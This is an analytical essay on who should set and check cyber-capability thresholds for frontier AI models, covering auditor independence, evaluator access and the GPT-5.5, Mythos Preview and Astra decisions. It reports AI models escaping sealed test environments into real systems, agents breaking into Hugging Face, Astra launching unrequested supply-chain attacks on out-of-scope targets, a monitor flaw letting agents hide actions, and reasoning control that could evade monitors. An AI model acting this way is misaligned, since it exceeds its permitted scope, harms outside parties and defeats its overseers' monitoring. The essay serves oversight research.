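The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. There is weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself in the second year. Duflo and colleagues also think the changes reinforce one another. A factory could still bribe an auditor it hadn't chosen if no one repeated the measurements, and a reputation for leniency would still bring an auditor more work if auditors weren't assigned at random.

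### What carries over to AI

The auditors in the Gujarat experiment checked pollution against limits they hadn't set. The results therefore support having an outsider judge whether a model has reached OpenAI's Critical level, but they don't show that a threshold from Berkeley or CeSIA is better placed than OpenAI's.

They also suggest that rules on conflicts of interest may not be enough. Gujarat had certificates, rotation and penalties, but more than a quarter of its audits were still false. AI companies and their evaluators now have similar rules, such as cooling-off periods, but the companies still choose who assesses them.

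Several conditions in Gujarat have no equivalent in AI. A factory that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, whereas AI companies mostly invite assessors voluntarily. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms were working, so it was practical to choose among them at random. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes only a handful of small groups that could assess frontier models, and not all of them specialise in cyber risk.

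Auditors in Gujarat could also use the same equipment at the same outlet, so a large gap between two readings was good evidence of a false report. AI tests are noisier. Suppose a model's true completion rate on a cyber range is 60%, and two honest teams each run it ten times. Their counts of completed runs will differ by two or more about half the time. If the teams also use different software or token budgets, they may disagree even more, though neither has done anything wrong.

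The closest equivalent would be a fund that pays a fixed fee, assigns a tester to each new model and has a second team repeat some of the runs on the same range with the same budget. It would also need enough runs to tell carelessness or bias from chance.

An honest test can still be a poor guide to danger. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results mean much outside the test setting. Tests can also cause harm. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from cyber test environments that were supposed to be sealed, and had then entered the real systems of outside organisations. This is evidence about how competently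 the tests were run, and doesn't suggest that anyone altered a result to please or embarrass Anthropic.

### Access instead of fees

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by not accepting payment from AI companies for its assessments. Its money comes from foundations, individual donors and AISI, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has said that several companies provide this for general research even when METR isn't assessing a particular model. She describes independence and trustworthiness as priorities in METR's fundraising.

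AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Barnes herself spent three years at OpenAI. In TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she says that she left in 2022 partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop the tests, and that she had been one of the company's most openly critical employees. Personal ties can make an assessor either lenient or hostile, and we can't tell which from a career history.

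METR's published work is better evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated AI research and judged that the report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. METR's objections included the size and wording of a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. An assessor that needed to stay on good terms with Anthropic would probably have kept these criticisms to itself.

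Still, access can create some of the same pressure as a fee. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models or groups of models. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three had no company involvement and covered DeepSeek or Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. METR can examine an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic only if the company invites it, and the company can decide not to invite it again.

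METR and Redwood acknowledged this pressure after they investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that a planned two days at OpenAI became six, over three visits. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected how they drafted and redacted the report.

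Publication terms vary widely, even for the same assessor. Early in 2026, METR studied the risk that AI agents inside four companies would act against their developers' intentions. It tested the companies' best internal models and could read the models' raw reasoning. METR (2026) says the companies could approve which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can't check the redacted evidence, but they know whether METR considers it important.

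The terms were stricter in June for METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR received the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post. It had deep access and no financial stake in the verdict, but OpenAI could still have stopped it from publishing an unfavourable one.

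### Guesses in place of records

Outsiders who propose a threshold have no launch date to meet, can hold every company to the same baseline, and can point out when a company quietly drops a number from its policy. Their main disadvantage is that they often have to guess what a company could look up.

Anterola and colleagues had to choose most of the values in their damage estimate themselves. A developer could replace some of these with data from its own records on how often suspicious users got round the filters and how many accounts it had closed for hacking. Those records would contain less information about how much the users stole, so even full access to them wouldn't turn the estimate into a measurement.

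Outsiders can't easily check a company's own tests either. Anterola and colleagues complain that developers often rely on private tests, and an outsider who tries similar ones without permission may be taking a risk. In 2024, more than 200 researchers asked AI companies to protect responsible testers, because broad bans on misuse had made auditors fear losing their accounts or facing legal action, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*. This is especially a problem for cyber thresholds, since a researcher who asks a model to break into a test network can look just like a criminal.

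Government backing doesn't remove these limits. AISI tested the safeguards on GPT-5.5 and, after six hours of expert work, found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round them for many kinds of request. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem but that AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration. AISI therefore couldn't establish how much risk remained at release. OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. This may well be true, but the public has only the company's word for it.

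Evidence about real attacks raises a similar problem. The two main cases in Jackson and colleagues' paper, the extortion of 17 organisations and the Chinese espionage campaign, come from Anthropic's investigations of its own users. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them voluntarily. But it chose which cases to describe, and an outsider would need its logs to check that AI had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The company has mixed incentives, because such a report shows both that criminals can misuse its model and that its security team can catch them.

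Jackson and her co-authors also use warnings from the FBI and Europol, which don't sell AI models. But these agencies learn mainly about crimes that victims report or investigators uncover, and a victim may not know that the attacker used AI. Security companies see more attacks, but they sell protection, so they have a reason to make the threat look large. Using several of these sources is safer than relying on any one, because their biases differ.

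### Security firms as co-authors

SaferAI's cyber risk report, by Murray and colleagues, is a mixed case. Of its 20 listed authors, eight are at SaferAI, two are at Cisco, which sells network and security products, and one is at Irregular, which tests models for AI developers. Others are at universities and research institutes.

Irregular's role matters because a company that sells tests could benefit from thresholds that require them. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named Pattern Labs, as Irregular was then called, among the outside groups that had helped check its models for key risks. OpenAI said these groups received early versions of o3 and candidates for the final release. Irregular therefore knows more about unreleased models than most academics, but it also has reason to stay on good terms with developers.

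These interests could bias a threshold in different directions. Cisco might gain if people thought cyberattacks were becoming more damaging, while a testing company might gain from a threshold that developers can accept and that needs frequent testing. There is no evidence that either interest affected SaferAI's figures. The report needed people who knew how attacks work, and many such people work in the security industry. SaferAI also published its assumptions for the ransomware scenario, so sceptics can check them. Knowing which authors made which estimates would help further.

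It seems fair to treat the report as independent of the AI companies' own thresholds, though some of its authors have commercial interests. Those authors could need stricter treatment if a client paid them to decide whether its model had crossed a threshold, because their verdict could stop the client's product launch.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists other ways assessors can become dependent on a company they assess. They may hold its shares, rely on it for regular contracts, or hope to work there later. Tlaie also worked on SaferAI's cyber report. Koivula and Tlaie take the German TÜV inspection bodies as a model. After a brewery's steam boiler exploded in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Industry funded that system too, but the association would lose money if a boiler it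 insured exploded. An AI evaluator faces no comparable penalty for passing a dangerous model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised similar access that month. Embedded evaluators could watch a model's training, question staff and look into problems that a test of the finished product would miss.

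Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. AFP reports that Anthropic would fund the work directly, although the company thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying that embedded evaluators should, at minimum, not belong to frontier AI companies, have other significant business with them, or accept rewards that depend on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, as Tom's Guide points out.

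Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve full reports and only redacted confidential information.

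Anthropic then went further with METR. By October 15, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still can't access customer data or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need permission to publish.

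OpenAI had tried a smaller arrangement in the summer. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received all 61 pages of the findings, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this. The access helped make OpenAI's systems safer, but it gave outsiders much less information for judging them.

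OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce followed on November 16. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes them but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge, because they are short pilots with limited access to staff and no access to internal messages. Apollo has a team of six for four months. OpenAI can't redact a finding just because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one large training run, which is narrower than the assessment it had proposed.

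Evaluators who rely on interviews will also learn less if staff think they could be fired for speaking candidly. Before the agreements, OpenAI had fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC that they believed they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes their account.

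These arrangements have so far done little to check cyber thresholds. OpenAI's four assessments concern misaligned behaviour and the safeguards around it, and none is meant to determine whether a model has reached High or Critical. METR has broader access at Anthropic, but the company's main policy no longer contains a cyber threshold to check. The ban on customer data probably also keeps METR from seeing many of the records that would show how often people use Claude for attacks.

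## Where independent and company thresholds agree and clash

No embedded evaluator has yet ruled on a company's cyber threshold, so the best way to compare company and independent thresholds is to ask what the outside proposals would have required for decisions companies have already made. Two episodes from 2026 have enough public detail for this: the release of two similar models in April, and OpenAI's September decision that Astra had reached its Critical level.

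### Two similar models in April

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, then added safeguards, launched a Trusted Access programme for vetted security users, and published a system card with the test results. Anterola and colleagues argue that Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High, but that Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. They add that Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a cyber range, in six of ten runs, compared with two for GPT-5.5.

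The six completions came from the newer version of Mythos Preview, though. The version AISI tested in April finished three runs. GPT-5.5 finished two in AISI's first result, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and chance could easily explain a difference of one run.

On AISI's separate expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap that The Decoder notes is within the margin of error. Anterola and colleagues also cite the five new exploits that Mythos Preview developed, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 is an older Anthropic model, and they give no such comparison with GPT-5.5.

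The two models looked about equally capable when the companies made their decisions. This strengthens the case study, because a difference in ability can't explain why only one of them crossed a formal threshold.

The case study leaves out that Anthropic limited access to its model. Halstead and Righetti of GovAI noted that no version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards was publicly available when they wrote. In May, AISI warned that access to "today's controlled capabilities" might spread over time. By September, Anthropic had different safeguards for ordinary users, verified defenders and approved attack teams. But its main policy did not commit it to limiting access. Anthropic could have opened Mythos Preview to everyone a week later without breaking any cyber threshold in that policy, and outsiders had no stated criterion for judging whether the limits were strict enough.

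The case also gives formal thresholds less support than it first appears to. Anterola and colleagues describe OpenAI's response as a "functioning threshold commitment", with a test result that clearly crossed a trigger set in advance. But OpenAI's definition of High doesn't mention the range or any other test, and OpenAI had already treated a model as High in February, two months before any model was known to have finished the range. OpenAI's vaguer threshold therefore led to safeguards earlier than the proposed floor would have.

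### The evidence that Astra was Critical

In August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which it hadn't yet released. It made the designation on September 1 and published most of the evidence two days later in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Some of this evidence came from benchmarks. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs a web page's code, into working attacks. Astra got a perfect score, but OpenAI thinks the model may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two zero-days.

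OpenAI's experts also told Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system. The experts were allowed to supervise for safety and check the results, but not to suggest ideas. Astra could run up to 64 subagents, copies that work on parts of a task.

After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the build it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It took Astra less than 12 hours to find a way for an ordinary user account to gain full control of the operating system.

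The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in its FrontierCyber test, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The successful attacks included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But according to the system card, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

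A strict reader could object that one browser and one operating system aren't the "many" hardened systems in OpenAI's definition of Critical, and that Irregular's result counts against the designation. The two sets of results may differ because the testers defined "hardened" differently or gave Astra different amounts of time and computing power. Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI is withholding the product names while the makers fix the flaws.

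OpenAI could probably have defended a rating of High, at least for a while, because the evidence left room for argument. It chose the stricter level instead, which is some reason to trust its judgement in this case.

### What the designation changed

OpenAI still released Astra, calling it the most capable model it had broadly deployed. Ordinary users got a version that refuses most offensive cyber work. OpenAI initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

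| Kind of request | Astra completes, ordinary access | Astra completes, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof-of-concept exploit | 2.4% | 92% |
| Authorised attacks to test a system's defences | 7.4% | 76.9% |

These limits can also affect legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards could slow, pause or stop tasks by mistake, including tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but in software that connects to Astra directly, the task ends.

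Inside the company, OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of Astra and monitored every use of the model with tools. It also required Astra-based models to pass alignment tests before staff could use them. Work that didn't meet the new rules had to stop until it did.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the threshold. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks because of the break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra played no part. It kept a larger training run on hold until August 28, four days before it designated Astra Critical. OpenAI said in August that the break-in and the early evidence about Astra together made stronger safeguards more urgent. The company might have done much the same after the break-in even without a Critical level.

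### What the UK institute found

AISI's published findings on Astra are mainly about whether people can keep it under control, which matters because OpenAI's safeguards rely partly on monitoring the model's written reasoning. AISI found that Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It could also solve much harder mathematical problems without writing any reasoning. Both abilities could help a model evade a monitor. AISI didn't test whether Astra does so, and it ran out of time to test the model on longer tasks with tools.

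A second AISI test, of a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, produced a more worrying result. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes Astra attacking simulated maintainers of freely shared software. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder corrupts software that the real target will later install. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, although nobody had asked for it and the victims were outside the scope of the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

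OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. In one, OpenAI placed tempting but forbidden targets near a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol went after them 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks and recorded 34 higher-severity warnings about Astra's behaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The results don't strictly contradict each other, because the tests put the models in different situations. But a reader who had seen only OpenAI's tests would have concluded that Astra was much less likely than its predecessor to attack systems it had been told to leave alone. Socket similarly says that OpenAI's results are evidence of better behaviour in the settings OpenAI tested, but not in every setting.

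### What the outside proposals would have required

The table applies the main independent proposals to the same decisions. Where testers haven't measured what a proposal requires, the entry is a judgement based on the nearest public evidence.

| Proposal | GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in April | Astra in September |
|---|---|---|
| Floor at the first full completion of The Last Ones | Enhanced safeguards for both models | Presumably at least the same; the proposal adds higher rungs but sets no trigger values for them |
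| METR's example tiers | Tier 1, judging by AISI's longest tasks: identity checks for advanced cyber use, monitoring and filters | At least Tier 1; Tier 2 needs tests on 40-hour tasks |
| Limit of $1 billion a year in added harm | No public access, even with filters; vetted access only if audits show that it works | The same |
| Berkeley's threshold for novel or highly sophisticated attacks | Arguably crossed | Crossed; a plan that includes refusing to release the model |
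| GovAI's worm scenario | Nobody has run the test | Nobody has run the test |
| The Beijing red line on autonomous cyberattacks | Depends on the meaning of "serious" losses | Prohibited, on an ordinary reading |

OpenAI's actions in both episodes are closest to METR's tiers. The floor's main advantage is that it would have treated the two April models alike. Anterola and colleagues propose two higher levels, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for breaking into hardened targets. Astra would probably have reached at least the first, but neither level has a numerical trigger yet.

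The limit on added harm conflicts most with company decisions, since it would have ruled out OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5. Anterola and colleagues estimate that the model would add $55.9 billion a year in damage if anyone could use it without special filters. Their multipliers for filtered access reduce this to a little over $30 billion, still more than 30 times the limit. They conclude that, as of June 2026, only internal use of the most advanced models was clearly acceptable.

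A Critical rating doesn't by itself mean that a model could produce a devastating worm like the one in GovAI's scenario. That worm depends on an exploit that spreads without anyone clicking on anything and gives the attacker high privileges. Astra's browser attack worked when the browser opened a malicious file, and its operating system attack required an existing account on the machine. Neither would be enough for such a worm. OpenAI's safeguards for Astra are still meant to cover the development of a wormable exploit, as well as attacks on critical infrastructure and multibillion-dollar intrusions into financial systems.

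### How each side fills the other's gaps

Companies already use outside tests to support their verdicts. Anterola and colleagues took GPT-5.5's score on AISI's range from OpenAI's system card, and the card for Astra includes results from both Irregular and AISI. Irregular's failure to break fully hardened targets is useful partly because it doesn't fully support OpenAI's conclusion. Because OpenAI published more than its verdict, readers can weigh this result against the company's own tests.

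Company data could also improve the outside estimates. Anterola and colleagues guessed that filters reduce exposure to 45–60% of its level under unfiltered public access. In OpenAI's tests, ordinary users of Astra got a working proof-of-concept exploit 2.4% of the time and Daybreak Blue users 92% of the time, so ordinary users succeeded about 2.6% as often. If that ratio held for every kind of attack, filters would reduce exposure far more than Anterola and colleagues guessed, but not to their target of about 1.5%.

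It won't hold for every kind of attack. Phishing messages look much more like ordinary writing than exploits do, and a determined attacker will try to get round the filters. When OpenAI tested prompts designed to do this, Astra refused 91.5% of them without the additional filters. An auditor could combine such figures with records of actual misuse to replace at least some of the guessed multipliers.

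The argument for a common floor is based on competition between companies, and Anterola and colleagues point out that the companies recognize this problem. Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind says its measures will protect society only if other developers provide similar protection.

Suppose checking the identity of cyber users costs a company $200 million a year in lost sales if its rival doesn't check, but only $50 million if both do, because users who dislike the checks have nowhere else to go (the figures are invented). If each company is willing to lose $50 million but not $200 million, neither will check without a common rule, even though each would if the other did. A floor can change this if each company believes the other will be held to it.

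A common floor would also cover companies that have set no threshold of their own. METR, as cited by Anterola and colleagues, found that nine of twelve published policies have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development.

The floor would be less effective against models that anyone can download. In 2025, AISI estimated that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the leading ones in cyber ability, and the gap has since narrowed. AISI doesn't know whether open models will match the jump made by GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. If they do, restrictions on the leading models will have given defenders some months to prepare. A floor would then also need to apply to the developers of open models.

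### Baselines, harm and access

The April releases show how much the baseline can matter. If a company judges GPT-5.5 by what it adds to the models already in use, the result depends on which models count. Compared with Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 adds almost nothing, because the two performed almost equally in AISI's tests. Compared only with models that have no access restrictions, it may add a lot. Google DeepMind's baseline of a world without generative AI avoids the question of which models to include, as does a floor fixed at zero completions. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using training compute as a first filter, then comparing each model with a reference model to see whether its abilities have changed materially. That could work well for deciding which models to test, but a company that kept updating the reference model would again have a moving baseline.

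Whether a threshold measures harm or ability matters more for Astra. OpenAI rated the model Critical for what it can do with the right tools and access, then concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns additional expected harm. If an assessor counted the safeguards before applying that threshold, a model like Astra might not cross it, and nobody outside the company would learn that it had dangerous abilities. The two companies would probably agree on the model's rating if the assessor ignored the safeguards.

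Anterola and colleagues think a common standard is feasible for OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's single level, because both describe help with large-scale attacks on defended targets. They don't think one is feasible for OpenAI's Critical level, which has no equivalent at the other two companies, so the companies have the least common ground on the most dangerous models.

The outside proposals are stricter than OpenAI about public release but can be less strict about a company's internal use. Anterola and colleagues set the risk from internal use at almost zero. That may be reasonable for the criminals in their risk model, who would have to steal the AI before using it, but it leaves out the Hugging Face incident, in which an unreleased model did the damage without any criminal using it. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for internal use, and its analysis of Astra treats unauthorised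 actions by the model as a separate danger from misuse. METR's template also restricts internal use, but only at Tier 2. The outside estimate of internal risk should probably move towards OpenAI's position.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended releasing Astra, and the company's leadership made the decision. Both had access to an internal report on the safeguards, but the public has seen only a summary. OpenAI says the full report contains information that could help attackers.

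The strongest part of the companies' case for flexible thresholds is that developers can't publish some of the best information about a model. A developer may know of a zero-day that hardly anyone else knows about, or of a way around its own filters that it is still working to block. A threshold that counted only public evidence would exclude both.

Fixed tests also go out of date quickly. By the time OpenAI assessed Astra, it had retired two evaluations it had used for High because models were close to the maximum score. It then found that ExploitBench, the public test that replaced them, might have leaked into the training data. If a law had named any of these tests, companies might have had to keep running it after it stopped being informative. The Frontier Model Forum adds that an advanced ability may later become a routine part of defence, so a dangerous level of ability could be ordinary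 a year later.

Flexibility can also help defenders. After Astra broke into the browser and the operating system, it wrote reports and patches for the flaws it had found, and OpenAI sent them to the software's maintainers. A rule that stopped all work at the Critical level might have prevented this.

But the same discretion can also let a company apply a threshold more loosely than it is worded. Anterola and colleagues give an example involving biological and chemical weapons. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic acknowledged that on a very literal reading of its higher threshold, "many models already" provide the "significant help" it describes. Anthropic decided that this reading didn't match the risk it was worried about, judged that Opus 4.7 hadn't crossed the threshold, and said it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic may well be right about the risk, but a company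 that can decide what its threshold meant after testing the model has made only a weak commitment. OpenAI had the same freedom when it judged Astra.

Stelling and colleagues found little in companies' frameworks to check this freedom. It often isn't clear who makes the final decision or who can veto it. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was also zero. Anthropic scored 75% on the second criterion, much higher than the others. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks currently do more to help companies improve their own practice than to help outsiders hold them to account.

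A floor would leave companies much of their discretion if it could only add protection. A company could rate a model above the floor on private evidence, as OpenAI arguably did in February, but it couldn't use such evidence to avoid the minimum safeguards once the model had finished the range. A mistake would do modest harm, since a model that reached the floor would need stronger safeguards but could still be released. A company with evidence that the test was misleading could still ask for a new one, preferably before its own model had reached the floor on the old one.

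### What gives a threshold force

The Seoul commitments are voluntary, and companies that broke them have mostly risked only their reputations. California's SB 53 goes further by making a company's own framework enforceable. But according to Anterola and colleagues, it penalises a developer only for failing to follow that framework, not for missing an industry-wide minimum standard.

That is right about thresholds, but SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents. It penalizes failures to do either, as well as certain false statements. None of these duties specifies how capable a model may become before it needs stronger safeguards. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small compared with the $1 billion in damage that the law treats as catastrophic.

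A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less, since it can't be fined for ignoring a cyber threshold that its framework doesn't contain. If it promises to keep a model from the public after a single full completion of The Last Ones, a regulator could find a violation from one test result and one product announcement. The April case is less clear-cut because, although Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold, its separate compliance framework has cyber tiers, which a Californian regulator would presumably look at first.

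The European Union gives its regulator more influence than California does over what a company's framework contains. The AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. One way to show compliance is to sign the code of practice, which requires a company to send the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk. The office can therefore object that a framework is inadequate, whereas SB 53 mainly allows California to object that a company hasn't followed its own framework. The possible fines are also much larger in the EU, at up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But companies still write their own thresholds under the code, so two companies could satisfy the AI Office with different ones.

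No regulator yet enforces a common minimum standard. Anterola and colleagues suggest that the EU code or a successor to SB 53 could give an oversight body the power to audit and penalise companies.

Companies could give the floor some legal force without a new law. If each wrote the same test, token budget and minimum safeguards into the framework it publishes under SB 53, California could fine any of them for ignoring the result. But each company could also remove the floor later, and the first to do so would put pressure on the others to follow.
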